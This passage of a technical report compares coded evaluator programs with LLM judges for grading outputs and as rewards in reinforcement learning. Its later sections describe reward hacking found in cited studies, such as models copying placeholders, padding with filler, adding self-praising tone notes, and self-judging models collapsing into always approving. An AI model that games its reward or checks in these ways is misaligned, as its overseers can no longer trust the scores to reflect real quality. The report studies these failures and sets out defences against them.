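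1. Opus receives one of ten rubrics, such as relevance, completeness or logical coherence, along with ten labelled pairs. It writes a Python function that scores a single response. The system discards functions that are too similar to earlier ones.
2. Each program scores both responses, and the system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The program votes for the higher-scoring response if the difference is greater than a threshold τ. Otherwise it abstains.
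3. The system uses the labelled pairs to choose the τ that makes each program most accurate, and keeps only the best programs. Between 8 and 21 of the 80 remain, depending on the dataset.
4. It combines their votes, giving more weight to programs that it estimates to be more accurate.
5. If the combined verdict is too uncertain, a judge model decides.

An example shows how the weights work. Suppose three programs are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and either response is equally likely to be better. If the most accurate program prefers response A and the other two prefer B, the odds in favour of A are

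(0.8 / 0.2) / ((0.7 / 0.3) × (0.6 / 0.4)) = 4 / 3.5 ≈ 1.14

A therefore has a 53% chance of being better, although a simple majority vote would choose B. The system would probably send such a close case to the judge. If all three programs preferred A, the chance would be 93%.

PAJAMA estimates these accuracies from how often the programs agree, which can go wrong if they share a fault. Several programs that all reward long answers will agree often and may seem accurate, and their votes will count as separate evidence even though they reflect the same preference for length.

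Without the ten rubrics, only 6 to 8 programs passed the selection, and accuracy on one dataset fell from 81.1% to 66.6%. Adding more programs helps only up to a point. Without any selection, accuracy averaged 62.1% for one randomly chosen program, and was 71.1% for 20 programs together and 71.4% for 50.

### Accuracy and speed

*Codifying the Judge* compares the programs with judge models on 17,594 pairs from five datasets. GPT-4 supplied the reference labels for 57% of these pairs, so the table also gives accuracy on the 2,594 pairs from the two human-labelled test sets.

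| Grader | Accuracy, all pairs (%) | Accuracy, human-labelled pairs (%) | Pairs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAJAMA, programs only | 78.1 | 71.6 | 439 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7 | 67.5 | 36 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 79.7 | 64.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 85.7 | 73.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7 | 77.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.8 | 77.3 | 8.8 |

The programs' overall accuracy is 78.11%, 7.6 points below GPT-5 Thinking's 85.72%. The paper calls GPT-5 Thinking the strongest proprietary judge, but GPT-4.1 scored higher, as did Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that runs on a single graphics card. On the human-labelled pairs, the programs are only 1.7 points behind GPT-5 Thinking and clearly ahead of the two weaker judges. The comparison favours the programs somewhat, because PAJAMA used labelled pairs from each dataset to write and select them, while the judges received no examples.

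The paper emphasises that the programs are 47 times as fast as OLMo-2-13B, a judge of similar accuracy, but they are only 12 times as fast as Qwen2.5-3B, which is also about as accurate overall.

Comparing the programs' cost with GPT-4's exaggerates the saving, because a developer who is satisfied with 78% accuracy doesn't need GPT-4. Qwen2.5-3B would grade 20,000 pairs in about nine minutes on the researchers' graphics card. If renting the card cost a dollar an hour, that would come to 15 cents, and the programs would break even only after about 940,000 pairs.

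### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

The researchers tested PAJAMA's last step with 20 open judges, sending between 3.4% and 100% of pairs to each, starting with the least certain. The table gives the most accurate combination for five of the judges.

| Judge | Judge alone (%) | Best combination (%) | Share sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 53.9 | 77.4 | 3.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 75.0 | 80.0 | 32.4% |
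| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7 | 81.3 | 42.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 81.6 | 82.2 | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.7 | 87.7 | 100% |

According to the paper, most combinations with smaller models are most accurate when 32% to 42% of pairs go to the judge. In the full results, this peak appears for only five of the 20 judges, which are 75% to 82% accurate on their own. Seven weaker judges did best with 13% of the pairs or fewer, and eight stronger ones with all the pairs.

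Sending a pair to the judge makes sense if the judge is more likely than the programs to grade it correctly. A judge about as accurate as the programs overall can still be better on pairs where the programs' confidence is low, so combining the two is more accurate than using either alone. A much stronger judge is better even where the programs' confidence is high, so leaving any pair to the programs lowers accuracy somewhat.

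Routing can still be worthwhile with a strong judge if speed or cost matters. Sending 42.1% of pairs to Qwen2.5-14B gave 84.8% accuracy, about 70% of the improvement from sending them all, at 2.3 times the speed.

These figures come from the test pairs themselves, so a developer who has to choose the share in advance may do a little worse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested cascades, in which a cheaper judge passes some cases to a more expensive one, and its results show how much choosing the settings in advance can matter. On one dataset, a cascade appeared to match the best judge for 45.5% of its cost, but this rose to 99.1% when the researchers set the cascade up on one part of the data and measured it on another. On a second dataset, the cost rose from 6.6% to 57.0%.

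### Bias in programs and judges

A cheap grader is not much use if it rewards the wrong things. PAJAMA tests for this by taking pairs of responses of similar quality and either swapping their order or adding rich formatting, fake references, gendered wording or filler to one of them. None of these changes should affect the verdict. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that changed.

| Grader | Order swapped (%) | Average of the four content changes (%) | Average of all five (%) |
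|---|---|---|---|
| PAJAMA | 0.0 | 15.1 | 12.1 |
| PAJAMA after editing | 0.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.1 | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0 | 9.5 | 15.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 93.5 | 1.8 | 20.1 |

The paper highlights that PAJAMA has a lower average flip rate than all three families of judge models, but this is only because its flip rate is zero when the order of the responses is swapped. Each program scores one response at a time, so it has no information about which came first. On the four content changes, PAJAMA flipped about two and a half times as often as Gemma-3-12B. Only the content changes are relevant to a developer who grades single outputs against a requirement, because a single output has no order to swap.

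Generated evaluator code isn't automatically free of order effects. In the first version of PAJAMA, swapping the order of the two responses changed 14% of verdicts, probably because its voting rule gave the vote to the second response whenever a program scored both equally. The revised version lets the program abstain.

A low flip rate doesn't always mean good judgement. OLMo-2-13B changed its verdict in only 1.8% of cases when the content changed, but in 93.5% when the order changed. It seems to have chosen mostly by position, which would explain why changes to the text rarely affected its verdict.

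PAJAMA was most sensitive to rich formatting, with a flip rate of 23.1%, higher than any of the nine judges in the comparison. This is unsurprising because one of its ten rubrics is an instruction to reward numbered lists, bullet points and headers. Another treats citations as a sign of factual reliability, which may explain the 20.3% flip rate for fake references.

The researchers then had Claude Code, a coding agent, revise the programs to ignore the four content changes. For example, it removed bonuses for lists and headers, and the flip rate for formatting fell to 13.7%. But the richly formatted response won 53.3% of the time, up from 48.9%.

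Both results can be true. A formatted response can win because of its formatting or because the programs already preferred it before the change, and the edits may have altered those original preferences. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the edited programs like formatting more. Still, a developer who looked only at the flip rate would miss that the edits changed which responses win.

### Random variation and repeated errors

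A judge's verdicts can vary between runs even if the developer fixes the model version and sets the temperature to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each under these conditions. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user prompts, two runs disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another benchmark, Sonnet's rate was 9.7%.

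Gemini's verdict varied across repeated runs on only 12.5% of comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Higher temperatures make verdicts less consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at temperature one.

Judges can be more consistent on single, specific checks. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 510 criteria five times each and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of them. But when every item has to pass, one changed rating can change the overall verdict, as *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out.

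Reusing one plan removes the variation that comes from writing it, but grades can still vary when the same plan is applied again. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measures this remaining variation by grading 400 code changes five times each with fixed rubrics.

Random variation mostly averages out over many outputs. Let *f* be the average chance that two runs disagree about whether an output passes. If the verdicts vary independently, the standard deviation that this adds to the measured pass rate is

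√(*f* / 2*n*)

With *f* at 5%, that is 0.7 percentage points for 500 outputs and 0.1 points for 20,000. Rankings can be similarly stable. Gemini chose the same top three of ten models in all ten of Ayyagari's runs, but Sonnet 4.5's top three differed between more than half of the pairs of runs.

A function's errors don't average out in this way. Suppose a function searches for "30 June", and 5% of a model's good replies say "the last day of the month" instead. The measured pass rate for good replies will be 5 points too low, whether the developer grades 500 replies or 20,000. If another, equally good model uses that phrase in 30% of its good replies, its measured pass rate for those replies will be 25 points lower than the first model's.

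Grading more replies won't remove that gap. Someone has to find the phrase that the function misses and correct the code. At PAJAMA's speed, regrading 20,000 pairs would then take less than a minute.

LLM judges also make systematic errors, sometimes the same ones as a cheaper model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, LLM judges repeated a cheaper model's wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. On all but one dataset, the excess was greatest where the cheaper model was most confident. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to the judge wouldn't send it these errors, and the judge might well repeat them anyway. A developer should therefore have a person check a random sample of the confident verdicts as well as the uncertain ones.

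### When the judge model changes

A developer can keep using a function for years, but the company that runs a judge model can withdraw it. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Many of the results in this report come from these models, and developers who use them as judges will have to switch to other models.

Even a small upgrade to the judge model can change the grades. When Ayyagari replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, about 5 of the 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard changed order. On MT-Bench, where judges score answers from 1 to 10, the average score for the same answers fell from 8.33 to 7.64. With a pass mark of 8, an average model would go from passing to failing. Yagubyan's two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-4.1-mini, agreed on only 76% of their majority verdicts.

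Before switching judges, a developer can run both on the same labelled outputs and compare their false passes and false fails. If the old judge is no longer available, the developer can use its stored verdicts instead. Keeping a copy of an open-weight model to use as the judge avoids forced changes, although the serving software and hardware can still affect the results.

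## Using the grades to train a model

In the uses described so far, the grades did not affect the outputs. Training a model on the grades changes its outputs, and an evaluator that rarely made mistakes before training can then make many.

### How training finds false passes

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs for each prompt, the evaluator scores them, and training makes those that score above average more likely. A bad output that the evaluator wrongly passes gets the same reward as a good one, so training makes both more likely.

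Suppose a share θ of the outputs is good at the start, and the evaluator has a false pass rate *a* and a false fail rate *b*. If training raises the probability of every accepted output in the same proportion until the model writes nothing else, the share of violations becomes

(1 − θ)*a* / ((1 − θ)*a* + θ(1 − *b*))

With θ at 10%, *a* at 5% and no false fails, the evaluator is right about 95.5% of the outputs before training, but violations make up 31% of the outputs afterwards. If only 2% of the outputs are good at the start, violations make up 71% after training. The same evaluator is therefore riskier for a requirement that the model rarely meets. Real training can produce even more violations, because a trick that works on every prompt is rewarded far more often than any particular good answer.

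A tone check coded as a word list has such a trick:

```python
FRIENDLY = {"thanks", "happy", "glad", "welcome"}

def friendly(output):
    words = [w.strip(".,!?").lower() for w in output.split()]
    return sum(w in FRIENDLY for w in words) >= 2
```

The reply "Glad you wrote. You missed the deadline, so that's your problem. Thanks." passes. A model can learn this without seeing the code. If one of its attempts happens to include two of the words the code checks for, training makes those words more common, whatever the rest of the reply is like.

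A judge model may not give a reply a higher score for containing "glad" and "thanks", but it may do so for a closing note such as "This reply keeps a warm and friendly tone throughout." If replies with that note score slightly higher on average, the model being trained will learn to add it and can leave the rest of the reply as curt as before.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score *J* as a sum:

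*J* = *r* + *B* + ε

Here *r* is the true quality, *B* is the effect of the judge's biases, such as favoring long or self-certifying answers, and ε is random noise. The model can learn to increase *B* but not ε. Raising the grade by increasing *B* is usually called "reward hacking".

### VerIF: code and a judge in one reward

After their pilot, Peng and colleagues trained models with a reward that averages two scores. Code gives 1 if an output meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise, and a judge model, QwQ-32B, scores the soft constraints the same way. The training set has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

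TULU 3 SFT, an open model that had learned only from example answers, rose from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval's strict scoring. The finished TULU 3, which its developers trained from the same starting point using about 271,000 preference pairs and code-based rewards, scored 79.7%.

The next table shows the results of changing the reward. Multi-IF tests instruction following over several turns of a conversation, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

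| Reward | IFEval (%) | Multi-IF, third turn (%) | CFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Judge for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Code and a weaker judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

IFEval contains only instructions that code can check, yet the code-only reward produced the smallest gain on it. Most of the training constraints are soft, and this reward did not cover them. On CFBench, the model scored lower than it had before training.

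The evidence for using code is weaker. Using the judge for everything lowered the IFEval score by 2.8 points, or about 15 of the 541 prompts, which could be chance. Combining code with the judge also scored highest on Multi-IF, but on CFBench the soft-constraint judge alone scored slightly higher.

During training, the reward rose faster with the judge alone than with code alone. Peng and colleagues suggest that the judge may be easier to "fit or hack", but soft constraints may simply be easier to learn, and a reward curve isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

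The judge was also slow. Scoring one batch of outputs with QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds on eight graphics cards, or about 80% of each training step. A smaller judge, trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts, took 120 seconds on one card, and the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval.

### Training on checklist feedback

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* uses its combined code and judge scores to rank response pairs for DPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each of 130,000 real user instructions, and the scores determined which was better. The researchers trained on the 40% of pairs whose two responses differed most in score on at least one checklist question.

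The model's strict IFEval score barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.6%. Its score on InFoBench, which has more open-ended constraints, rose from 78.1% to 84.1%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 51.3% to 54.6%. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the model's scores on IFEval (to 68.9%) and InFoBench (to 76.1%), so the checklist's separate questions seem to have mattered more than the judge's overall assessment.

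All the responses were generated before training, so the model has less opportunity to find the evaluator's mistakes than in VerIF. Even so, in early experiments the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a question to every checklist, with the maximum weight, about whether the response directly addresses the request and suits its context.

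### Soft-SVeRL: judged and coded rewards on the same data

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compared coded and judged rewards for training Command R7B on the same 56,339 prompts. All the prompts use IFEval's types of instruction, so code can check exactly whether a response follows them. For the judged reward, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist. A judge then answered yes or no to each item, and the reward was the share of yes answers.

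| Reward | IFEval (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 | 87.60 |
| Judge, GPT-OSS-20B | 84.20 | 89.60 |
| Judge, GPT-OSS-120B | 85.00 | 90.20 |
| Code | 88.92 | 87.80 |

On IFEval, the judged rewards gave about three quarters of the improvement that the coded reward gave. This comparison favours the coded reward, because IFEval uses the same kind of checks. On MATH500, a set of maths problems unrelated to the training, the judged rewards did better.

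Most of the gap on IFEval came from the checklists. After 200 training steps, the model scored 87.20% when trained on grades from code and 84.00% when trained on grades from the larger judge. When that judge used the true list of constraints instead of DeepSeek-R1's checklist, the model scored 86.58%. Better checklists would therefore have closed 2.6 of the 3.2 points, and a perfect judge would have closed the remaining 0.6.

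This is surprising because the judge made many mistakes. On outputs from the untrained model, it passed about 29% of the violated constraints and failed 14% of the satisfied ones. These errors probably did little harm because few of them followed a pattern that the model could learn to exploit.

Rewarding the share of satisfied items gives partial credit to outputs that fail the requirement, but averaging the item verdicts also reduces noise. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average of *K* yes/no verdicts is at most 1/(4*K*), compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict. Itemised rewards beat one overall verdict with the smaller judge (84.20% to 80.80%), but the overall verdict was slightly ahead with the larger judge (85.58% to 85.00%).

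Dash and colleagues also let the model judge its own outputs during training. The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The reward can rise because the model writes better outputs or because it becomes a more lenient judge. Both involve changing the same parameters, and leniency was evidently easier to learn. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse".

By contrast, using a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge made the trained model neither better nor worse (73.83%). To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues also trained the model on labelled verdicts, took several votes on each item, and penalised yes votes on outputs that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.02%, still well below the models with a separate judge. An evaluator function can't become lenient in this way, because training doesn't change its code.

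### Passing the check without following the instruction

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of reward hacking when code does the grading. An instruction asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. The checking script looks for a pair of double brackets, so a model can pass by copying `<<title>>` literally.

They measured this behaviour with "trip wires", which are instructions that invite a known trick, each paired with a small program that detects the trick. The tricks are copying placeholders, writing lists of empty entries, repeating characters or words to reach a required count, and copying section markers without writing the sections. The hack rate is the share of these instructions on which the model uses at least one trick. When the reward came only from scripts, the hack rate of a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 65.74%.

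Guo and colleagues' main defence against hacking, IntentCheck, uses a judge model to check whether the output does what the user actually wanted. An output earns the reward only if it passes both IntentCheck and the ordinary checks. They report that IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A 7-billion-parameter judge worked almost as well as one with 32 billion. Penalising the model being trained for moving too far from its original behaviour, a standard precaution in reinforcement learning, didn't prevent the hacking.

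A model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high hack rate, while the best model trained with IntentCheck scored 87.43%. IFEval can't detect these tricks because it uses the same kind of scripts as the reward. A developer who compared only the IFEval scores would choose the model that hacks more.

The reward didn't use the trip wires. If it had, the model could have learned to avoid only the tricks they detect. The trip wires cover only four kinds of trick, so a low hack rate doesn't rule out others.

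### Stronger judges and missing criteria

Judges have the same problem, and its size depends heavily on the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own written criteria. In each field, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

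A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the training judge's verdicts. The last column of the table gives the share of newly passed criteria (those an output had not passed at the previous checkpoint) that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge and field | Agreement with the panel before training (%) | New passes the panel rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9 | 39, rising to 65 |
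| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 19–28, no upward trend |

By the end of training, the whole panel rejected about two thirds of the new passes that GPT-4o-mini gave in medicine, although an agreement of 83% might look acceptable for grading ordinary outputs. The trained model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the score was still improving at the end.

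Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the output met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In another 35%, the judge credited something that the output only implied or left out. In the rest, the output was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point. Splitting criteria with several parts into separate checks would probably prevent many mistakes of the first kind.

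A stronger judge can't make up for missing criteria. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge during training, strong judges preferred the trained model only when they used the criteria, and otherwise preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Many criteria asked only whether a particular point was present, which rewards long answers full of claims.

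Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell, without consulting a panel, when to stop training. The model answers each question with the criteria in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answer without them. This gap narrows as the model absorbs the criteria. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

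Other recent defences change the criteria themselves:

- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for exploitable defects in the criteria and repairs them before training starts.
- *CARE* (2026) points out that criteria fixed in advance can't anticipate tricks that emerge during training, and it revises them as training proceeds.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores all the outputs for a prompt on the same random subset of criteria, which makes it harder for the model to rely on exploiting any one of them. It also has a second, stronger judge grade the outputs at regular intervals, outside the training.

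### Exploiting and repairing the evaluator

The ExecRubrics and ExecJudges papers both acknowledge that readable rules make gaming easier. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to trigger a program's checks without meeting their purpose, especially if the program supplies the reward. Agichtein and colleagues warn that someone could tune a search system to a published program's rules. Neither group tested the risk.

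Readability matters most when a person is exploiting the grader, or when a model has seen the code. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model receives only its score, so what matters is mainly how easily it comes across a trick and how reliably the trick works. A trick that works on a function works every time, while a judge may accept it only sometimes, which makes it harder to learn.

Guo and colleagues found some support for this. The hack rate rose slightly when they removed the judged criteria and left only scripts. Peng and colleagues suspected the opposite, that their judge was easier to hack than their code. Both could be right, because whether code or a judge is easier to hack depends on what is being checked. A model can't fool a correct word count, though it can reach the required number with filler. A word list for tone is much easier to fool, probably easier than any decent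 judge.

Code is easier to repair once somebody notices a trick, because a developer can edit the responsible line and retest the function. But if the check measures a proxy, it will still measure one after the repair. For example, if the tone function required each friendly word to appear in a full sentence, the model could learn to add "Thanks for reading this sentence." Repairs may also fail on new outputs, as with ExecJudges.

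A judge's weaknesses are harder to list, because reading the prompt or the plan doesn't reveal them, and it is harder to fix one without changing other verdicts. But switching to a stronger judge can remove many weaknesses at once, including ones nobody has identified. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, this worked well for errors in applying the criteria, but not for what the criteria left out.

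With either kind of reward, the training score can keep rising while the outputs get worse. A developer therefore needs a second evaluator that isn't used to compute the reward. The developer should also regularly read some of the highest-scoring outputs, since any trick that raises the score without meeting the requirement is likely to appear there.
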